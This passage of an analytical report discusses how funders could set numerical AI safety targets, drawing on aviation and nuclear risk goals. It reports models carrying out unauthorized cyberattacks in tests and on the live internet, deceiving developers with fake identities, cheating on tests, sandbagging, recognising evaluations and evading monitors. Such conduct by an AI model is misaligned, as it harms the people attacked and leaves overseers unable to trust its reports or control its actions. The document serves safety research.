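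Later work has dealt with the problem in two ways. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide for grant applicants from a funder now called Coefficient Giving, asked for research on models that competently pursue a forbidden goal. It excluded cases where a model just makes a mistake, because the funder expected those to disappear as models improved. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared each model with itself before and after safety training, so an improvement couldn't come from switching to a more capable model.

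### Four draft targets

| Quantity | Latest value | Draft goal | Date | Side condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert hours needed to defeat a model's safeguards | Several hours (2025) | 1,000 hours | 2029 | No increase in refusals of harmless requests |
| Share of simulated tasks in which a model completes an unauthorized attack | 29.2% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Less than 0.3% | 2028 | The model still completes authorized tasks |
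| Share of audits that find a planted flaw | 42% (automated auditors, July 2025) | 90% | 2028 | Few false alarms |
| Score on an audit of ten known alignment failures | 72% (Claude Opus 4.8, August 2026) | 95% | 2028 | No loss of other abilities |

The goals and dates are only examples. DOE derived its target of a dollar per watt from the price of wholesale electricity, but funders have no comparable way to judge whether 0.3% is low enough. To derive a safety target, someone would have to start from the probability of disaster that people are willing to accept.

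### Hours needed to defeat a model's safeguards

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add separate programs that block such requests. Testers check these safeguards by trying to get around them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measured how long its experts took to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The time rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. This figure is from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, as summarized in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). The safeguards of every system AISI tested could still be bypassed in some way.

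This quantity is the most like dollars per watt of the four. An hour of expert work means the same thing to everyone, and it has a price. If an expert costs $150 an hour, a safeguard that takes 1,000 hours to defeat would cost an attacker $150,000, which would stop most amateurs but not a government.

The main objection is that the number can fall sharply without any change to the safeguard. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once a computer can search for jailbreaks, the hours a person would have needed are no longer a good measure of how safe the model is. A target would have to let testers use the best tools available that year, because attackers will have them too. The same safeguard might then score 500 hours one year and 5 the next, which is harsh on the developers.

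Whoever sets the target also has to decide whose hours count. If five experts need 5, 20, 40, 60 and 200 hours, the median is 40 hours. But if the fastest expert publishes the method, everyone else needs only minutes. The target should therefore use the lowest figure, which will tend to fall as more people try.

Gains can also disappear from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, describes the model as harder to jailbreak than its predecessor. Two months later, OpenAI found "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in GPT-6.2 and had to adjust what the models refuse, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This is less of a problem for a solar cost target, because builders retain what they have learned about making plants cheaply.

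### Unauthorized actions in simulated tasks

In September 2026 AISI reported on how often OpenAI's models attack computer systems without permission. It gave each model a security task in a simulated environment and watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. AISI switched off the models' cyber classifiers, the separate programs that normally block hacking. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

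Here the newest model did worst, so nobody could meet this target just by waiting for abler models.

The 29.2% depends on how AISI set up the test. Astra often asked for permission first, and an automatic reply told it to decide for itself. Astra sometimes treated that reply as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that a human probably hadn't written it. An evaluator who accepted such replies as permission would report a lower rate. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still completed attacks, but only occasionally. A few sentences of instructions can therefore change the same model's rate considerably, much as electricity from one solar plant could cost 5.0 or 6.1 cents per kilowatt-hour depending on DOE's assumptions.

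With solar, however, the different assumptions gave similar answers. OpenAI's own test ranks the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI built it after its agents broke out of an internal security test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The new test measures how often a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. Without production safeguards, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

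| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: goes beyond the authorized target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI: completes a supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Both results can be right, because the tests cover different behavior. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, suspects that OpenAI fixed the specific problems it had seen without addressing their cause. He called this "whack-a-mole" in comments reported by Transformer, a publication about AI. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives figures from OpenAI's other tests that support his view. In realistic work environments, Astra misbehaved only two to three times less often than Sol. In a simulation of everyday coding work, the most serious kind of misbehavior listed there was about half as common, and milder kinds were almost exactly as common as before.

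This is fairly good evidence that the 0% overstates the improvement. But Astra did as well as Sol or better on everything except the supply-chain attacks, so the evidence doesn't show that Astra is worse overall.

Results for Anthropic's models also vary from test to test. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview continued an attempt to sabotage safety research 7% of the time and that Claude Opus 4.7 never did. But in separate security tests, Opus 4.7 broke the rules in 9.1% of runs.

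An accident at AISI suggests that this behavior isn't limited to simulations. AISI ran a security test 122 times, and in 10 of those runs (8%) agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organizations. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The models and tasks differed from those in the September simulation, so the 8% rate can't be used to confirm the 29.2% rate.

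OpenAI has already used this kind of result to decide on a release. In September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026)). A company can make that decision without a target for 2028, because it only needs to know whether the new model is good enough to release now.

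### Models that recognize a test

The main objection to any target of this kind is that a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, reported that the share of cases in which a model's written reasoning showed it thought it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run. The researchers also found evidence that this awareness reduced misbehavior. After they trained OpenAI's o3 model to stop acting covertly, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but they couldn't attribute all of that drop to better intentions.

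A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Say a model breaks the rules in 10% of the tasks it believes are real and 1% of those it recognizes as tests. Its measured rate is then:

measured rate = 10% × (1 − share recognized) + 1% × share recognized

| Share of tests the model recognizes | Measured rate | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8% | 10% |
| 20.6% | 8.1% | 10% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 10% |

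The error is tolerable at 20.6%, but at 90% the developer could announce an 81% reduction even though the model's behavior in real use hadn't changed. This could happen without anyone cheating, because ordinary training may make models better at noticing that a task looks artificial.

An evaluator can leave out the runs in which the model mentions a test, but some models may recognize a test without saying so. AISI called simulation awareness the main limitation of its Astra results and has begun to measure it directly. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) examined whether four models, acting as research assistants in an AI company, could tell a test from real use.

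Evaluation awareness is a growing problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model on November 17, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz, who quotes that finding, expects future versions to be aware all the time unless OpenAI changes course. A funder setting a target for 2028 should plan for that possibility.

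### Cheating on tests

A model can also spoil a test by getting the right answer in a forbidden way. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had checked for such cheating had tried it. The models had to find hidden strings of text in simulated computer systems, but they sometimes used shortcuts that the rules prohibited. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

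Models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often didn't mention it in their reasoning, so AISI may have missed some cases. The differences between models are also small compared with the uncertainty. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol (12.6%) and GPT-5.5 (11.4%) are within that margin.

Cheating can affect other measurements much more. METR, a research organization, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026 METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR didn't consider these figures robust.

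The time horizon measures ability rather than safety, but setting a safety target requires the same decision about scoring. None of the choices DOE had in 2017 could have changed its result by a factor of 25.

### Planted flaws and the interpretability goal

Researchers can test auditors by building a model with a known flaw and asking them to find it. The researchers know the right answer, which they almost never do with an ordinary model. Open Philanthropy compared these deliberately flawed models to a "challenge trial", in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to see whether a vaccine works.

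Anthropic ran an early version in March 2025. Its researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored it during training, and to hide this. Three of four auditing teams discovered what the model was doing, and the fourth had much less access to the model and its training data. In July 2025 the company had AI agents do the audit. A single agent found the flaw in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%.

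Some flaws are harder to find, such as "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. In December 2025 AISI published a similar exercise comparing ten methods for detecting sandbagging, and the auditors couldn't reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones.

These exercises come closest to measuring progress toward Dario Amodei's goal for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that the company aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This goal has a date and a rough threshold, since "most" means more than half. But he didn't list the problems or give a baseline, and "reliably" could mean 80% of the time or 99.9%. "By 2027" could mean by the beginning of the year or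 by the end.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced that it has met the goal. The 42% figure falls short of "most", and the agents that produced it also used methods other than interpretability, such as interviewing the model. The figure is more than a year old, though, and today's tools are probably better. Mythos 5's actions on the live internet are a more recent reason to doubt that the goal has been met. In October 2026, after the damage had been done, AISI published its examination of why the model had behaved that way.

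Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, which is the main objection to using them for a target. Software engineers have long planted errors in programs to estimate how many real ones remain, with this formula:

total real flaws = real flaws found / share of planted flaws found

If auditors find 8 of 10 planted flaws and 20 real ones, the formula gives 20 / 0.8 = 25 real flaws, so five remain. But if real flaws are only half as likely to be found as planted ones, the auditors have found 40% of them, so the total is 50 and 30 remain. The auditors' results would be the same in both cases.

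A program could reduce this error by having one group plant flaws that resemble past incidents and another group search for them. The second group should also examine models without planted flaws, since an auditor who reports a problem every time would otherwise score 100%. With those precautions, the share of planted flaws found is a reasonable target for people who build auditing tools, but a poor measure of whether a particular model is safe.

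### Repairing known failures

Chen and colleagues studied whether AI agents could do safety research themselves. They chose ten known alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and revealing private information. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to propose training methods, try them on a small model for about 30 minutes at a time, and compare the results.

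The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half of the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of their scores. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third, the ordinary average is 60%, but the geometric mean is only 20%. As with the rules for technological fixes, multiplying keeps a good result in one place from hiding a bad one elsewhere.

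For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In two runs on sycophancy, the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap on the benchmarks they were working on. They still beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers, although those researchers couldn't test and revise their proposals. The agents' best score was also the highest of roughly 150 noisy results, so luck probably raised it.

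The 72% in the table of draft targets comes from a further experiment. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, then tested the resulting model in simulated conversations covering all ten failures. It scored 65%. The version Anthropic released, which had much more extensive training, scored 72%.

Chen and colleagues found that the AI agents doing the research also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

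A target for the share of known failures repaired penalizes a program for finding new ones. If a program has repaired 9 of 10 known failures and then discovers 5 more, its score drops from 90% to 60%, although the models are no worse and the researchers know more. A manager with that target has a reason to stop looking for new failures. Setting the list in advance removes that incentive, but the target then covers only failures that were already known. After the Astra tests, AISI wrote that spotting failures that earlier models never had "remains an urgent and open technical question".

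*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises the more general worry that important parts of alignment research have no clear test of success, so AIs doing this research could produce convincing work with systematic errors that nobody notices. Developers would then be confident that a model was safe when it wasn't. Chen and colleagues largely accept this, and limit their claim to failures that benchmarks can already measure. For those failures, their evidence is good, and the share of the gap closed is a sensible way to compare training methods.

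### One target in full

Of the four, the rate of unauthorized attacks is closest to what people actually want from a safe system. A complete version might look like this:

> By the end of 2028, each of the five most capable AI models on sale will complete an unauthorized attack in less than 0.3% of simulated tasks. An attack is unauthorized unless a human approved it. The baseline is GPT-6 Astra's rate of 29.2% in September 2026. Each year, evaluators who don't work for the developers will write 1,000 new tasks and keep them secret until testing is over. They will state the limits of each task plainly and test the models with separate safeguards switched off. They will also report how often each model showed signs of recognizing a test. To pass, a model must complete at least as many authorized tasks as GPT-6 Astra did.

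The last condition excludes a model that does no harm because it refuses to do anything. Keeping the tasks secret makes it harder to train a model for the test, and the rule about human approval settles the question of automated replies.

The 0.3% figure determines the number of tasks. If a model's true rate is 0.3%, the chance that it completes no attacks in 1,000 independent tasks is 0.997^1,000, or about 5%. A model that completes none in 1,000 tasks therefore probably has a rate below 0.3%. If it completed one, the evaluators could be equally confident only that the rate is below about 0.5%, so in practice the model has to complete no attacks in all 1,000 tasks.

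Meeting this target would be a hundredfold improvement, far more than SunShot's factor of four, but it still might not be enough. If companies ran a million such tasks, a rate just under 0.3% would mean almost 3,000 attacks. The evaluators would need about three million tasks to show in the same way that the rate is below one in a million.

The baseline isn't ideal either, because it comes from one company's model and one kind of attack. Results from the first year's tests on the new tasks should replace it before anyone claims an improvement.

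### Trying to divide the target

DOE divided its target of one dollar per watt among the parts of a solar plant. To divide the attack rate similarly, researchers would turn the safeguards back on and give each layer of protection a share. Training should keep the model from attempting attacks, a monitor should catch most of the attempts that still occur, and a sandbox (a sealed computing environment) should contain the rest.

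These shares multiply rather than add. If the model attempts an attack in 10% of tasks, the monitor misses 10% of attempts, and the sandbox fails to contain 10% of those missed, then attacks succeed in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of tasks. Three teams could each work toward 10%, and if all of them reached it, the whole system would do better than the 0.3% target.

But the multiplication works only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the monitor and the sandbox each stop the nine in ten attempts that are clumsy, but the tenth is skillful and gets past both. Each team measures a failure rate of 10% and reports that it has met its target, yet attacks succeed in 1% of tasks, ten times the calculated rate. This is plausible because a model that is good at one kind of evasion is probably good at others. AISI warned that sandboxes and monitoring could both become less reliable as models improve.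 OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading some monitors that read its reasoning.

The teams can also undo each other's work. Chen and colleagues note that fixing one alignment failure can make another worse, so when they trained Opus 4.8, they rejected any method that did this to a significant degree. Solar components also affected one another, but DOE had a formula that let a manager calculate what a more efficient module would save on racks and labor before anyone built it. There is no such formula for predicting how training against deception will affect a monitor's chance of catching an attack, so someone has to test the whole system after each change.

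A funder could instead divide the target by type of behavior, with one share for malicious code, another for fake identities and so on, but the list is incomplete. The measured rate leaves out any type of misbehavior that nobody has thought to test for, whereas the builder's bill would have included a cost even if DOE had left it off its chart. The first sign of an untested misbehavior may be an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

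## Numerical targets for AI safety based on the probability of disaster

A test can show that one AI model attacks computers less often than another, but not how rare such attacks need to be. Aviation and nuclear regulators first decide how large a chance of disaster people should have to accept, and engineers then work out what each part of the machine must achieve.

### One in a billion per flight hour

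The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classifies the failures of an airliner's systems by the harm they could do. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the highest acceptable chance for each class:

| Class of failure | Effect on people aboard | Highest average chance per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
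| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The last figure comes from the Concorde program of the 1960s. British aviation officials put the chance of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours, and estimated that 10% of those accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems. They reasoned that all such system failures together should cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours. To avoid having to add up every hazard, they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

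1 in a million × 10% / 100 = 1 in a billion

*AMJ 25.1309*, a European guidance text, points out that nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets an overall target until engineers have analyzed all its systems. The team designing the brakes needs its own target before then. DOE divided its dollar-per-watt target for a similar reason.

The 100 is only an assumption, however. An aircraft with 300 possible catastrophic failures, each just within its limit, would have three times the intended total risk.

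A billion hours is 114,000 years of continuous flight, too long to measure the risk in test flights, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts. Suppose an aircraft has two pumps and needs only one, and each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of failing during a one-hour flight. The chance that both fail is 1 in 2.5 billion, which is within the limit of 1 in a billion. This assumes the pumps fail independently, but a fire could destroy both. The FAA therefore asks for separate studies of shared causes such as fires, burst tires and maintenance errors. It also requires that, apart from narrow exceptions, no single failure can lead to a catastrophe, whatever its probability.

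The FAA doesn't treat a calculated probability of one in a billion as proof of safety. A manufacturer can't rely on the calculation if experience shows that the failure does happen, and the FAA says the figures aren't goals for the accident rate. It considers the probability of mistakes by pilots or mechanics infeasible to calculate. For some emergency evacuation equipment, it couldn't define suitable scenarios, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

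Complex systems, including software, are another exception. Engineers may be unable to test every state of such a system, so the FAA lets manufacturers follow a disciplined development process, which is stricter where a failure would do more harm. The agency accepts an airliner's software based largely on how developers wrote and checked it, without a measured failure rate.

### The nuclear safety goals

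The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its safety goals in August 1986, seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island. The main goal is that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the life and health of the people around it. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* gives two numerical limits that define this more closely. For an average person living within a mile of the site, the risk of a quick death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

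If other accidents kill 5 people in 10,000 each year, the reactor can add at most a risk of 5 in 10 million. The NRC based its target on risks people already live with, much as DOE based its target on the price utilities already paid for electricity.

Engineers can't design a cooling system from a cancer rate, so the NRC also needed numerical targets for the plant itself. Its 1983 draft said a large-scale core melt should normally happen less than once in 10,000 years of reactor operation. The commissioners left that number out of the 1986 goals, but in 1990 they called the same rate of core damage "a very useful subsidiary benchmark". For new designs, they also accepted a target that the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, should fail in no more than one in ten such accidents. Together, the two targets allow no more than one core-damage accident with containment failure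 in 100,000 years of reactor operation.

Dividing the goal this way produced inconsistent limits. In 1986 the commissioners had also proposed a limit of one large release of radioactivity per million reactor-years, ten times stricter than the two plant numbers combined. NRC staff spent years trying to define "large". In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was supposed to represent, and the NRC gave up. Anyone who divides a target should check that the parts, when combined, still match the original.

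If 100 reactors each just met the benchmark, the country could expect one core-damage accident per century, so the benchmark is less demanding than it may sound. The NRC's advisory committee also wanted a number for how well staff run a plant but had no way to calculate one. The commissioners agreed that good operation was vital and treated the quality of operation as a major source of uncertainty.

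The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has called the industry's risk calculations too optimistic. The calculations covered damage to the reactor core but not to the used fuel in storage pools, and the NRC required plant owners to do them without setting minimum standards. The advisory committee had conceded a "fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk" in 1987, but it still expected the goals to make decisions by the NRC and the industry more consistent. In 1990, the commissioners decided to use the goals to judge whether their regulations were adequate, but not as a licensing requirement for individual plants.

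### How many trials a small probability needs

The previous draft target for AI attacks required 1,000 clean trials to show a rate below 0.3%. The same reasoning works for any rate. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. Evaluators who want 95% confidence look for the highest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time:

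(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A single failure raises it to 4.7.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

By this rule, regulators would need 30,000 reactor-years without core damage to confirm the NRC's benchmark from experience alone, which would take 100 reactors 300 years. Confirming the FAA's figure for one type of failure would take 3 billion flight hours, or about 340 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night.

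Computer scientists have studied this problem for decades. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center concluded that statistical methods can't establish the reliability of software on which lives depend, because the testing would take far too long. They also examined two possible solutions.

The first is to use a reliability growth model, which predicts how often the program will fail from the record of bugs found and fixed so far. Butler and Finelli found that these models still need excessive amounts of testing. The second is to have separate teams write the same program and run the versions side by side, so that if one fails, another can still work. If two versions each fail once in 30,000 hours and do so independently, both fail together about once in 900 million hours. But programmers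 may find the same part of a problem difficult and make the same mistake. Showing that the versions are independent at such low failure rates would require testing them together for about as long as before.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) also argued, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, that the requirements for the most critical software often exceed what anyone can demonstrate, even if the software meets them. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concluded that science can justify only "relatively modest" claims about a program's reliability. An international standard for safety-critical electronics still recommends statistical testing, though according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way.

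People can easily overestimate a system's reliability because it hasn't failed yet. Suppose evaluators start out thinking every failure rate is equally likely. If a system then runs for 1,000 hours without failing, they should give it only an even chance of getting through the next 1,000.

### Why AI systems are harder to test

AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers because they can run thousands of trials at once. If a simulated task costs $2 to run, 3 million of them cost $6 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. A bound of one in a billion would require 3 billion trials and cost $6 billion. But the 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and both assumptions may be false for trials of AI systems.

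Evaluators won't write 3 million different tasks by hand, but they might write 3,000 and have a computer make 1,000 variations of each, changing names and file contents. If a model's behavior depends mainly on the underlying task, this amounts to only 3,000 independent trials, and the bound is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in a million.

Failures in real use can also be linked. A worn pump fails on one aircraft, but every copy of an AI model has the same flaws, so a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the rest. The average failure rate could therefore be low even if there is a small chance of very many failures on the same day.

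Making trials representative is even harder. Attackers search for the rare input that makes a model fail and then use it repeatedly, so the failure rate depends on how hard they try. Users also give models new tools and tasks that evaluators didn't anticipate. A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Developers release new models every few months, and evidence about the old ones may not apply to the new ones. Evaluators also can't safely stage the situations that matter most, such as giving a model real control over a power grid.

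Testing can still support narrower claims. A company that uses an AI agent only to sort invoices could count the agent's mistakes over millions of real invoices, and the 3/n rule would work fairly well as long as the model and the invoices stayed much the same. The rule is least useful for the rare disasters that a national safety target would cover.

### Proofs instead of trials

One response is to replace testing with mathematical proof. In the 2024 paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

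For an AI system that controls the batteries on a power grid, the world model would describe how demand varies and how often power lines fail. The specification might limit the probability that the controller causes a blackout to one in a million per year. A valid proof would cover every situation in the model, including ones that no tester had thought of, so nobody would need 3 million years of operation without such a blackout to show that the controller meets the limit.

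The obvious objection is that the model may be wrong. If a heat wave pushes demand above the range the model covers, the proof is still valid but no longer applies to the grid. The objection is stronger for more general systems, since nobody has equations for how millions of people will respond to an AI system's advice. "Harm" is also much harder to define than "blackout".

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this approach with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The program began in 2024 with three parts: software for writing models and checking proofs, AI trained to help build the models, and real applications. ARIA planned to develop a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within proven limits, and to persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only in this way. In 2025 nine research teams began work on applications with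 "quantitative safety guarantees", according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

In May 2026 the program's new director, Nora Ammann, published a revised plan. In *Safeguarded AI*, she explains that ARIA moved the £18 million meant for training AI models into the proof software because AI had advanced faster than expected. She also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient, for instance by using AI agents to write software and prove it correct.

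The program's applications now focus on cybersecurity. A call in the summer of 2026 offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team building verified defenses, and £2 million to £3 million to a team trying to break them (Innovate UK Business Connect, *ARIA*). The first round of a further call closed on October 31, and ARIA expected to fund only a small number of projects through that call. The program is due to end in late 2027.

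Ammann's plan addresses some of the objections to proofs. The models can include uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to, and software can watch for signs that the real world no longer matches the model. Finding a proof for a large neural network may be very hard, but AI can search for one while a small, trusted program checks the result. Engineers already do something like this for control systems. They look for a quantity that the controller always reduces, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Once they find one, they can check fairly easily that the system will settle down.

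These answers are good for power grids and software, where engineers can describe the system and say what counts as a failure, but much weaker for a general-purpose AI agent. Ammann acknowledges that as computers take over the proving, people have to trust the specifications and assumptions, which someone still has to check. ARIA funded six teams to work on questions like whose values a specification should reflect.

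Safeguarded AI has no target equivalent to SunShot's dollar per watt. Individual proofs may include a maximum probability of harm, but the program's plan measures progress by the kinds of systems researchers can verify and how close the results are to real use. The plan's clearest number is for the economic potential of applications, which should be hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

### Safety cases

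*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case can use several kinds of evidence. Safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI companies became interested in them.

For an AI coding agent, the main claim might be that it won't cause serious damage inside one company's network. One supporting argument could be that the agent has no access to critical systems, with a list of its permissions as evidence. Another could be that a monitor stops dangerous actions, with test results as evidence. The developer can give a number, such as the share of attacks the monitor misses, where there is good data, and a reasoned argument where there isn't. The FAA similarly combines calculations with engineering judgment.

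The 3/n rule still applies to a safety case. If the case claims a one-in-a-million chance of disaster after 1,000 tests, it has to support that number with something besides the tests. But a reviewer can see where the case goes beyond the test results and ask for better evidence.

The main criticism of safety cases is that developers write their own and want them to succeed. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they missed the danger that probably destroyed it. Independent reviewers with the power to refuse permission would help, if they had enough time and expertise to challenge the developer's argument.

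A safety case for releasing a model may also come too late, because a model can do damage during training or testing. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI tightened its internal controls and held back its largest planned training run of one kind, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A developer could write a safety case before such a run starts. Because the model wouldn't exist yet, the case would depend more on the strength of the sandbox than on the model's good behavior.

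### Proposed limits on AI risk

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI developers agreed to define thresholds for intolerable risk. Most have defined them by what a model can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes these "capability thresholds" as a stand-in for risk, which in established risk management means the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a company might add safeguards once a model can help someone build a weapon, without estimating how likely anyone is to build one.

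Many companies also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* criticizes them for using different baselines. The choice of baseline can matter a lot. If every new model is 10% riskier than the one before, and each developer compares its model only with the last one released, ten releases in a row could each pass as a small increase, even though the total risk would be 2.6 times as high as at the start.

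OpenAI's safety framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't say how small the chance of such harm must be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework 10% on its criterion for stating risk tolerance with probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, argues that regulators can't consistently enforce a standard of "meaningful uplift", a phrase for the help a model might give to someone making a biological weapon, until someone defines "meaningful" with a number.

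In 2025 the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students proposed that AI companies calculate the probability that a very powerful AI would escape human control. They called this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who said he had approved the first nuclear test after learning that the chance of a runaway reaction was slightly less than one in three million. The proposal would make companies publish the probability, but it doesn't set a maximum.

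*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favors thresholds and says capability tests don't replace risk estimates. But it warns that estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe depend on debatable assumptions. It also recommends that thresholds cover smaller harms that add up, which a limit on single disasters would miss.

The Concorde method would require more assumptions for AI than it did for aircraft. Suppose a government accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an AI disaster that kills thousands of people. Dividing that risk equally among five developers and 20 kinds of disaster would limit each developer to a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of each kind. The British officials had records of how often aircraft crashed and roughly why. Nobody has such records for AI disasters, and the list might need 200 kinds instead of 20. A developer could report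 a risk just under its limit, and outsiders would have no good way to disprove it.

This is a strong reason not to license a model on the basis of such a number, but a weaker reason to have no number at all. A government that accepts a "meaningful" or "significant" risk has still accepted some probability of disaster without saying what it is. An AI regulator could take the NRC's middle course by publishing the level of risk it considers tolerable and using it to judge whether its rules are strict enough. It would hold developers to requirements it can check, such as secure sandboxes and outside testing.

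## Funding AI safety research without a single target

A regulator can require a secure sandbox without knowing the exact chance of disaster. A research funder has a different problem, because hundreds of applicants may promise to make AI safer and there is money for only some of them. SunShot's managers could at least ask how many cents per watt a project might save. AI safety funders have no comparable question, and one could argue that this makes their field a poor subject for a research mission:

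1. To run a mission, funders need a shared way to choose projects, compare them and stop the bad ones.
2. A single number for the outcome gives them one.
3. AI safety has no such number.
4. Funders therefore can't run AI safety research as a mission, or can do so only badly.

The argument has a gap. Step 2 is only that a number is enough, but the conclusion follows only if nothing else would be enough.

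### What the number did for SunShot

Funders need some way to choose, compare and stop projects, but SunShot's numerical target met only part of that need for DOE. DOE left the target out of its criteria for choosing research topics, funded projects that had no cost figure, and described no rule for stopping a project.

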